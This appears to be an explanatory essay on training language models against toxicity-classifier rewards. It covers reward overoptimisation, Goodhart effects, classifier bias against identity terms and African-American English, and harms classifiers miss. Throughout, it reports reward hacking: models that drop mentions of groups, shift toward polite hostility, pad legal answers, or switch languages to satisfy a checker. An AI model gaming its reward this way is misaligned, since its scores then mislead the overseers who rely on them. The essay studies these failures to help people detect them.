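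Once the abuse is gone, the only score difference left is between plain harmless text at 0.02 and polite hostility at 0.01. A hundredth of a point is negligible in a measurement, but training multiplies the odds of polite hostility against plain text by e^(0.01/β). That factor is 1.05 at β = 0.2, 2.7 at β = 0.01 and 7.4 at β = 0.005. Since plain text starts out seven times as common, a factor of 7.4 makes polite hostility slightly more common than plain text.

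Harm rises at the bottom of the table because polite hostility scores lower than plain text. If plain text had scored 0.01 and polite hostility 0.02, harm would have kept falling, to 2% at β = 0.005. At β = 0.2, swapping the two scores would change the harmful share only from 13% to 12%, so there would still be a large gap between the 86% improvement in score and the reduction in harm of about a third.

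Using a logit as the reward, as Hugging Face's tutorial does, makes small differences near zero count for more. If the two logits are mirror images, such as 2 and −2, then scores of 0.02 and 0.01 correspond to neutral logits of 1.95 and 2.30. The difference in reward is now 0.35 instead of 0.01, and the harmful share at β = 0.2 is already 45%. (The same β is a weaker restraint on a reward with a wider range, so a developer who switches to logits would need a larger one.)

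### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured how a proxy and a goal diverge throughout training. Human judgements would have been very expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to choose between answers to written instructions in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and scored the outputs with the gold model too.

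The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. They called this overoptimisation. They fitted one curve for best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the KL of the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

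One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a very small proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which got 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which got 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. (The best of 30,000, about a pothole, got 0.55 from the gold model, so the smooth curves describe averages over many prompts rather than what happens on each one.)

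Training could go further before the gold score fell when the proxy was larger or had been trained on more data, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues also note that independent, normally distributed noise could not have produced these curves, because the gold score would never fall under that kind of noise. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

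The gold model was not a person, and none of this work was about toxicity. But the proxies learned from the language model's own answers, whereas R4 Target and Perspective learned from text that people wrote. So I expect a toxicity classifier's score to stop tracking toxicity earlier in training than the proxies' scores stopped tracking the gold model's.

Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the training data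 from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score achievable with each proxy grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over that range.

A rise and then a fall in true quality is the clearest sign of overoptimisation, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that it is not the only one. A model may exploit the proxy from the start, or raise its proxy score while true quality stays flat. In the four-type example, for instance, the score improves by a fifth between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1, while the harm barely changes.

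### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The KL penalty limits how far the trained model moves from the base model, but the classifier determines the direction. No value of β in the four-type example brings the harmful share below 13%. If the classifier had given 0.95 to all harmful text and 0.02 to all harmless text, β = 0.2 would have cut the harmful share to 0.2%. The KL (0.21 instead of 0.19) and the final score (0.022 instead of 0.024) would have been about the same. A developer who saw only those two numbers could hardly tell the two outcomes apart.

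Gao and colleagues saw something similar in practice. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on the KL the model had reached, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. But it raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Even a very small KL does not protect against some kinds of error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, whose enormous values are rare but not exponentially rare. If the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³, for example, the base model produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A model that produces such an error once in every thousand outputs, and otherwise behaves like the base model, gains at least one point of average reward at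 a KL of only 0.013. If it instead produces an error above a million once in every million outputs, the gain is at least as large, the KL is about 0.00003, and nearly all of its outputs are exactly as harmful as before.

Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Rewards for ordinary text followed a roughly normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but a model that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 points of reward, at a KL divergence of 13.

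A toxicity probability can't have this problem, because a reward between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1. A raw logit has no fixed ceiling, so someone who trains on logits should look at how the rewards are distributed. Bounded rewards don't prevent the more ordinary failure, which occurs in the four-type example even though every score there lies between 0 and 1.

Loosening the penalty provably raises true quality indefinitely if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a very weak Goodhart effect with normally distributed errors. Gao's gold scores fell anyway. Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because the errors were not independent of quality.

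Training on an imperfect score can fail even when the score's errors average out to zero. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling outputs that were overrated by chance, and strict enough selection brings average quality back to where it started. A toxicity classifier that is reliable on blatant cases and erratic on borderline ones could fail in a similar way.

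### When light training is enough

Developers can reply that they don't train nearly this hard. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a high proxy reward goes along with genuine quality early in training. In the four-type example, harm also falls at first, from 20% to its minimum of 13% as β decreases to about 0.23.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give a condition for how long this lasts. In the ideal case, where training reweights outputs exactly according to the formula, more optimisation improves true quality as long as proxy and quality have a positive covariance among the model's current outputs. If each output is either harmful or harmless, the condition holds when the harmful ones have a higher average toxicity score than the harmless ones. In the example, the averages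 before training are 0.48 for harmful outputs and 0.09 for harmless ones. At β = 0.25 they are 0.031 and 0.028, so a little more training still reduces harm. At β = 0.2 they are 0.018 and 0.025, and from there on, training increases harm.

A positive correlation between reward and acceptability in the base model's outputs therefore shows only that the first steps of training go in the right direction. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. Their probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2%, their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation is positive, but the third output has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability. Under the reweighting formula, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.86 at β = 0.05, then drops to 0.55 at β = 0.005.

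Choi and colleagues then predict the gain from light optimisation, using a sample of outputs that several people have rated. Their estimate is A√K + B·K, where K is the KL divergence, A measures how closely the proxy follows the ratings, and a negative B means the gain is levelling off. This estimate predicted the gains on held-out summaries, translations and stories better than A alone. But they tested it only up to a KL of 0.10, and in their one experiment with actual training, the model achieved about half of the ideal gain. They didn't test toxicity. In the four-type example, a KL of 0.10 corresponds to a β of just under 0.5, well before the turning point.

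The effect of a scoring error also depends on how often the base model produces the text that exploits it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified kind of model, that wrong rewards have almost no effect if they apply only to outputs the base model hardly ever produces. This guarantee weakens exponentially as training goes on. It would cover a bizarre string of symbols that happens to fool the classifier, but not polite hostility that makes up a tenth of the outputs. A reward that is too low can even help if it keeps the model from settling on a common but mediocre output. For example, a classifier that is too hard on mild rudeness might speed up the move to courteous text.

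Aouad and colleagues propose that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. This rule assumes that the comparisons reflect the true goal, if noisily. More labels of the same kind would not help a classifier if its labellers consistently missed polite hostility.

Even light training can do harm when the KL is tiny. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a language model learning legal reasoning from a proxy reward. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of a planned 476, its accuracy on 84 test questions was 50%, 44% and 33%. Over the same steps, the proxy reward improved from −0.35 to −0.09 and the logged KL stayed below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers were longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

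## Whose harmless speech is flagged, and what does a trained model inherit?

In the four-type example, training almost eliminated harmless text with identity terms or dialect, because the invented classifier scored it at 0.60. Identity terms are words for groups of people, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "black". Real toxicity classifiers also overestimate the toxicity of such text, mostly because of their training data.

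### Identity terms

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues described the problem in a classifier they had built at Jigsaw. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. The ratio was five for "queer", four for "homosexual" and two for "Muslim".

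The labels behind these figures may all be correct, since people do use "gay" as an insult. But training adjusts a classifier to reduce its errors on the training data. If that data contains few harmless uses of a word, the classifier can do well by raising the score whenever the word appears, without learning to tell an insult from a description.

To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues made 77,000 examples by putting 51 identity terms into template sentences. Half were toxic ("I hate all ...") and half harmless ("I am a ... person, ask me anything"). Only the term changes within a template, so any difference in error rates comes from the term. False-positive rates varied widely between terms. Yet the same classifier had an AUC of 0.960 on ordinary comments, meaning a random toxic comment scored higher than a random harmless one 96% of the time, so a developer who looked only at that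 figure would have missed the problem.

### Dialect

With dialect, the labels themselves may be unreliable. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets labelled by crowd workers. They used each tweet's wording to estimate the probability that it was in African-American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them, or in what they call White-aligned English. The estimated probability of African-American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

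Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. The first wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second classifier's rates for wrongly applying the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. This disparity did not show up in accuracy either. The first classifier was more accurate on African-American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%), probably because the workers had labelled most of the tweets in African-American English offensive, so flagging nearly all of them matched most of the labels.

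Those labels would be fair if the tweets were more offensive. To test this, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each version of the task. One version named the tweet's dialect, another asked workers to think about the author's likely race, and a control version did neither. Workers said whether a tweet could offend anyone, scored as 0 for "no", 0.5 for "maybe" and 1 for "yes". The average for tweets in African-American English was 0.55 in the control version and 0.44 in the other two.

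So at least part of the original rating came from what the workers didn't know or didn't consider. The experiment can't show which average is right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Perspective showed the same pattern. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African-American English understand the second sentence as harmless. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found evidence of racial bias in all five (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*).

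### Reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and a newer audit

Two other kinds of harmless speech use the same words as abuse. Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves as a sign of belonging. Counterspeech challenges hateful statements, often by repeating them. In both cases the meaning depends on who is speaking and what they are replying to, and the classifier's input includes neither.

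Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, checked whether commercial services still made these mistakes. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries to five services, using four datasets that were half hateful and half not. The datasets were ToxiGen (largely machine-written text with implicit hate), Civil Comments (long reader comments), SBIC (posts with stereotypes) and HateXplain (short, explicit posts). The table gives the share of non-hateful texts that each service flagged.

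| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | SBIC | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 21.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 9.0% | 41.1% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 12.9% | 44.2% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 32.0% | 61.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 76.8% |

Perspective's false-positive rate ranges from 1% to 42% depending on the texts, so a single published rate is a poor guide to how a classifier will treat a language model's outputs. On ToxiGen, where its rate was low, it also missed three quarters of the hateful texts. Some of its false positives may be correct by Perspective's own definition, because flagging a rude post that isn't hateful counts as an error in this table. Google's service is harder to defend this way, because it flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although 200 of the 400 were harmless.

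The researchers also swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term. The bias was weaker for some other groups, and sentences about Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than those about white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing a neutral identity term from the test were labeled "hate speech", so a classifier trained on such data would face the same imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found.

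Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false positives and sorted them by cause. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% of the false positives for Perspective, whose developers had worked on this problem, and 15% to 27% for the other four services. Perspective's largest category was slurs in harmless text, at 23%. Counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9% of each service's false positives, and dialect for 1% to 7%. These are shares of each service's errors in two datasets, so they don't measure how often a service flags a given kind of speech.

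Outsiders can measure such disparities in Perspective, but they can't tell whether a dialect gets high toxicity scores because of the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were. They also cite evidence that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

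### From the classifier to the language model

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested whether this bias reaches the language model. They applied four detoxification methods, all based on the same labelled reader comments, to a medium-sized GPT-2. The methods were further training on non-toxic comments, filtering (keeping the least toxic of ten outputs), PPLM and GeDi. GeDi combines the model's probability for each next token with that of a smaller model trained on the labelled comments.

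They measured the damage by perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. A good method would raise perplexity on toxic text and leave it unchanged on harmless text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

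To test dialect, the researchers used pairs of tweets with the same content, one of each pair in African-American English. Before any steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets as on their counterparts. As the researchers turned up GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. They had used Perspective to select harmless tweets, so the test left out harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flags. The effect on those might have been even worse.

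Perplexity can become extremely large when a method nearly forbids a few common tokens. At GeDi's default strength it was nearly infinite, and Xu and colleagues used a setting a hundred times weaker for their main comparison. Their human evaluation is therefore more informative than the ratio of 400. They had the models continue the first halves of 50 tweets in each kind of English for 30 tokens. Three crowd workers compared each result with a continuation by ordinary GPT-2.

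The workers found all four methods less toxic than GPT-2, but over 80% found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic. On prompts in African-American English, quality was lower by every measure, and relevance fell most. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation for relevance only half as often as on White-aligned prompts. One prompt was about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and GeDi continued it with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The exact sizes are uncertain with 50 prompts per dialect, but the drop appeared with methods that work in quite different ways, so Xu and colleagues blame the data that the methods share.

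Welbl and colleagues found a similar effect when they filtered training data with Perspective and measured the model's loss, the logarithm of perplexity. A model trained on unfiltered data predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African-American English had a loss of 5.53 before filtering, compared with 4.77 for White-aligned English, and filtering widened that gap.

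As the researchers intended, the strictest filter raised loss much more on the web documents that Perspective rated most toxic (by 0.9) than on those it rated least toxic (by 0.17). But the first group also includes any harmless text that Perspective mistook for highly toxic text.

Not every loss of this kind is a harm. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model shouldn't write reclaimed slurs, even if people can use them safely, because it has no identity. They grant that some applications are exceptions. Their argument is reasonable for slurs, but much weaker for how well a model understands what users write or whether it will discuss a subject. Xu and colleagues give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could talk about Christianity but not Islam. They also warn that speakers of African-American English may have to switch to another kind of English to get a useful answer.

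### Does reinforcement learning pass on the same bias?

The two studies show what happens when a biased classifier, or the data behind one, filters text or steers a model as it writes. Neither used reinforcement learning, but a classifier used as a reward should have a similar effect, because training makes text with low toxicity scores more likely, whatever the reason for those scores.

The formula for the ideal trained model gives an idea of the size. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the toxicity score and β is 0.2. A sentence that scores 0.24 higher because it contains "gay" has its odds against the majority version divided by e^(0.24/0.2), or about 3.3. For Perspective's scores of 0.95 and 0.06 for the two sentences about seeing someone yesterday, the factor is about 86. (Both figures assume that the base model could have written either sentence and that training reaches the ideal solution,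 which real training only approaches.)

A classifier's errors about dialect may affect a trained model differently from its errors about identity terms. Reinforcement learning corrects only what the model writes during training, and African-American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in the web corpus that Welbl and colleagues used. If the model hardly ever writes in a dialect, the classifier's errors about it have little direct influence, as Shang and colleagues proved for rare outputs in general. The model would then respond to a user who writes in the dialect with behaviour it learned from other people's prompts, and only testing can show how well that works.

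Direct tests are scarce. The nearest on dialect is *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which tests 17 popular reward models for bias against African American Language (a newer name for the dialect). Reward models predict which of two outputs people would prefer. The tests cover how well the models predict preferences in the dialect, whether they prefer White Mainstream English, and whether they steer a conversation towards it. These are general reward models rather than toxicity classifiers, and finding bias in a reward model doesn't show that a language model trained with it is also biased. But developers could catch the problem most easily by testing the reward model.

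### Why the training score cannot show the loss

Suppose 2% of a model's continuations mention a group harmlessly and the classifier gives each of them a score above 0.5. The model writes nothing toxic at all. On the RealToxicityPrompts test, with 25 continuations per prompt, its toxicity probability would be

1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 40%

If training teaches the model never to mention the group, the figure drops to zero, although only a subject has disappeared.

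Welbl and colleagues found that, after the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the outputs that still scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring outputs to be harmless. A developer could have easily lowered the score further by removing the word.

Scoring groups separately doesn't solve the problem if the same classifier scores them all. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the filtered model's toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective, was 22% after tweets in African-American English and 14% after tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters saw similar levels of toxicity for the two. The gap in Perspective's results would also close if the model learned to answer every prompt in White-aligned English.

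Perplexity is a useful second measure, but it can also miss what is lost. Welbl and colleagues prove that filtering a model's outputs can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where ε is the lowest rate at which the filter accepts an output and n is the length of the text in tokens. This is because a filter that makes a text k times less likely lowers the logarithm of its probability by at most ln(k), and the loss per token averages that drop over all n tokens.

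The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning. In the four-type example, harmless text with identity terms or dialect became about 15 times rarer at β = 0.2. For a text of 30 tokens, that adds ln(15)/30 ≈ 0.09 to the loss per token, which raises perplexity by about 9%. A developer could easily dismiss this as a normal side effect of training. So although a large rise in perplexity is good evidence of bias, a small rise doesn't rule it out.

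A plain count would work better. If the developer counts how often the base model and the trained model mention each group in answer to the same prompts, a fall from 2% to zero is obvious, and the count uses no toxicity classifier. (It works only for groups and words that somebody thought to list, and it can't tell whether the mentions that disappeared were friendly or abusive.)

### Debiased classifiers and rewards

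Classifiers can be improved with little effort. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected identity terms harmlessly, enough to give each term the same proportion of toxic examples as the dataset as a whole. They measured unevenness by adding up the gaps between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, so most of the unevenness remained. (Each gap is at most 1 and there were only 51 terms, so the totals probably cover all ten training runs.) Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

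False-positive rates are also the wrong check for a reward, because they depend on a threshold and reinforcement learning uses the score itself. Suppose harmless sentences score 0.30 with an identity term and 0.05 without it. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier has no false positives. But at β = 0.1, the difference of 0.25 still divides the odds of sentences with the term, relative to those without it, by about 12.

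Dixon and colleagues illustrate the point with an imaginary classifier that scores every comment containing "short" higher than similar comments containing "tall" or "average". It separates toxic from harmless comments very well within each group, with an AUC of 0.93, but the AUC drops to 0.79 when the groups are mixed. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea into a set of measures that compare whole distributions of scores between groups. It also introduces a large test set of real comments in which crowd workers marked the identities mentioned. Such measures suit a reward much better than an error rate at one threshold does.

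Jigsaw then ran a public competition to build classifiers with less identity bias. One of the models in Unitary's *Detoxify* uses the competition's data and scored 0.936 on the competition's bias metric, close to the winning 0.947. Unitary still warns in the documentation that its models are likely to flag swear words whatever the author's tone or intent, which could disadvantage vulnerable minorities. The metric concerned mentions of identities, so a good score is little evidence of how a model treats dialect or reclaimed slurs.

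Faal and Schmitt went further and put a debiased classifier into the reward. Besides toxicity, their classifier learned to recognise which genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations a comment mentions. Representing identity separately is meant to make the classifier less likely to confuse it with toxicity. They then tested the trained GPT-2 on prompts from Wikipedia sentences about different groups.

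| Prompts about | Toxicity probability before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 3.4% | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 2.0% | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Women | 52.5% | 2.2% | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 43.4% | 2.0% | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| Religions | 45.3% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 95.1 |

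These results are encouraging. The seven-point gap between prompts about African Americans and European Americans closed, and perplexity fell for all the ethnic groups, whereas a bias like the one in Xu and colleagues' experiments might have raised it. But perplexity rose by a third for religion. This could be because the model learned to avoid the subject or because it became less coherent on it.

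The toxicity figures come from Perspective, so a model that avoided mentioning the groups would also have scored well. Faal and Schmitt computed perplexity over generated continuations rather than text written by people, so their figures are hard to compare with those of Xu and colleagues. A bland continuation that changes the subject can have low perplexity. Faal and Schmitt also didn't test prompts in dialect.

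It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the debiasing. The F1 score, which combines false positives and false negatives into one figure, was 0.766 for a classifier that learned only toxicity and 0.894 for the one with the extra tasks. That is a large gain, but the scores aren't broken down by group. Faal and Schmitt didn't train a second language model with the simpler classifier as its reward, so the figures for the groups might have been just as good without the extra tasks.

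## Which harms does the classifier miss?

When a classifier gives harmful text a low toxicity score, the language model isn't penalised for it in training, and the text counts as a success in the final test. Some causes of these false negatives are easier to fix than others. More training data can help a classifier recognise a veiled insult, but it can't help with text that is harmful only in the context of a conversation the classifier never receives.

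### Hostility without slurs

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of 29 tests for finding which kinds of hate speech a classifier misses. The tests are based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people from organisations that work on online hate, and they contain 3,728 short sentences in all. Each test covers one kind of sentence, and most sentences come from templates with a gap for one of seven groups. At least four of five annotators agreed with each label.

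In December 2020 the researchers tested Perspective's "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5. This score is closer to a measure of hate speech than Perspective's main toxicity score. They also tested two versions of BERT, an older Google language model, after training each on a different set of labelled tweets. The table shows the share of hateful sentences that each classifier caught.

| Kind of hateful sentence | Perspective | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset |
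|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with swear words | 100.0% | 82.9% | 72.9% |
| Plain statement of hatred ("I hate ...") | 98.6% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| Implicit insult ("... belong in a zoo") | 85.0% | 71.4% | 61.4% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 66.0% | 60.4% | 41.0% |

All three classifiers missed a larger share of the implicit insults than of the plain statements. They did even worse on slurs, so an explicit word helps only if the classifier has learned it. Perspective also wrongly flagged 84% of the sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, and 96% of those that negate it, such as "No ... deserves to die". Perspective seems to react more to hostile phrases than to the meaning of the whole sentence.

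HateCheck's sentences are deliberately easy. They average nine words and exclude humour and other cases on which people disagree. The researchers warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one weakness. Vidgen and colleagues report that classifiers from their later rounds did better on HateCheck, which is mildly reassuring about R4 Target. But Vidgen and his co-author Zeerak Waseem also worked on HateCheck, so the classifier and the test may share assumptions about what hate looks like.

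*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) covers subtler material. It contains 274,186 statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups. Half of the statements were meant to be toxic, and 98.2% of the full set contain no slurs or swear words. One statement praises a group's talent for sport and entertainment while implying that it has no other. On a sample that people had checked, HateBERT, a version of BERT for abusive language, had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. After training on ToxiGen, it reached 0.96.

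Much of this blind spot therefore comes from the training data. But the gains were smaller on text that people wrote: from 0.60 to 0.71 on social media posts with stereotypes, and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the dataset by Vidgen and colleagues. (The first score on ToxiGen may also be unusually low, because the researchers had made some of the statements especially hard for HateBERT.)

In the 2024 audit of commercial services, Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, although it had caught 85% of HateCheck's implicit insults in earlier testing. Jigsaw had updated the model between the two tests, but the greater subtlety of the ToxiGen texts probably matters more. Some of the apparent misses may also be harmless text with the wrong label. In a small check by Hartvigsen and colleagues, people confirmed the intended label for only 68% of the statements that GPT-3 wrote from toxic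 prompts by the ordinary method.

Researchers can clean up such labels with a classifier, but the resulting test then leaves out any hate the classifier misses. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming site Twitch, took 20,000 hateful examples from ToxiGen and kept only those that a RoBERTa classifier had scored at 0.8 or higher.

*Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) introduces a third benchmark, *SASS* (Selected Adversarial SemanticS), which covers manipulation and harassment as well as hate. The researchers wrote 250 examples in ten categories, eight of them harmful. Perspective gave a score of 0.116 to a sentence offering to keep someone's secret in return for obedience, and 0.358 to "We don't admit people from your race in this forum".

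The overall results need two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are really toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers rated 181 of the 250 examples toxic. Perspective flagged 34 examples, and its published precision and recall imply that nine of those flags were correct. Its precision was 9/34 ≈ 0.26, its recall 9/181 ≈ 0.05 and its F1 score 0.08. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

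That result exaggerates the problem. The researchers wrote most of the examples to get a low score from Perspective, and they checked that it did for 15 of every 25. They also supplied the human ratings. On 1,000 tweets from an ordinary hate speech benchmark, Perspective's F1 score was 0.48. *SASS* shows that polite blackmail can get a low toxicity score, but it doesn't measure how often Perspective misses harm in general.

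### Context that the classifier never receives

A language model's answer "Yes, every one of them" is harmless if the question was "Have you read her novels?" and hateful if it was "Should we deport people of that religion?" Hugging Face's tutorial gives the classifier only the continuation, so both answers earn the same reward. Scoring the conversation too, as Fernando's exercise did, supplies the context but makes the reward depend partly on other people's words.

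In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective treats toxicity as a property of isolated text, while people judge it by who is speaking to whom and by the norms of their community. Raters in a study by Sap and colleagues gave milder ratings when their attention was drawn to a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race, which supports part of this argument.

That experiment concerned speech that seems worse without context; the evidence is weaker for hostility that seems harmless without it. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) read high-scoring tweets that annotators had labelled neutral and found many possibly hateful replies that nobody could judge without the earlier tweet. A better classifier trained on labels like these would have the same problem, because the annotators lacked the context too.

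### Other languages and longer texts

Perspective gave an English obscenity followed by "let it go!" a score of 0.97, but gave the same phrase with the Hindi equivalent 0.10. Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, a study of 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico. They put words from the tweets into template sentences and measured how much each word changed the score. Some local slurs barely changed it. The researchers then asked 25 people in each country to rate how offensive such words were. They generally rated the words that had a weak effect on the score as less offensive than the worst insults, but more offensive than the words that had no effect.

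Perspective has the opposite problem in German, where it scores text as more toxic than the same text in English. In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median toxicity score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Italian tweets showed no such drop when translated (the median difference was −0.006, compared with 0.085 for German), which suggests that the drop wasn't caused by machine translation softening the language. A moderator using Perspective would have removed about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

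A handful of exact values also accounted for more than a tenth of the German scores, which suggests a fault in the model. Nobody outside Jigsaw could inspect the model to find the cause.

A developer who uses such scores as a reward for a multilingual model would penalise harmless German text and fail to penalise some abusive Hindi. The model might also learn to switch languages, as Qwen did in the arithmetic experiment when the checker rejected answers in English.

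Perspective also missed harm that appeared late in a long text. It scored only the first 501 characters, according to work by Anna Talas and Alice Hutchings that Hartmann and colleagues cite, and Jigsaw's published documentation didn't mention the limit. The limit doesn't affect the 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts. But 501 characters is about 85 words of English, so more than two thirds of a 300-word answer would have no effect on the score. A developer who knew about the limit could split the answer into pieces and score each one.

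### Harm outside the definition

Perspective's developers didn't set out to measure some harms. If an assistant kindly tells someone with chest pains to sleep it off, the advice could kill them, but it isn't rude and gives them no reason to leave the discussion. A low toxicity score is correct by Perspective's definition, so a more accurate toxicity classifier wouldn't help.

The same applies to the statistical biases that Welbl and colleagues describe. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about doctors and makes the doctor a man in 950 of them. Each story may be perfectly inoffensive, and a classifier that scores one story at a time has no way of detecting the pattern. (An openly stated stereotype is different, because it appears in a single text. *SASS* includes a sentence claiming that boys are better at maths, which Perspective scored at 0.246.)

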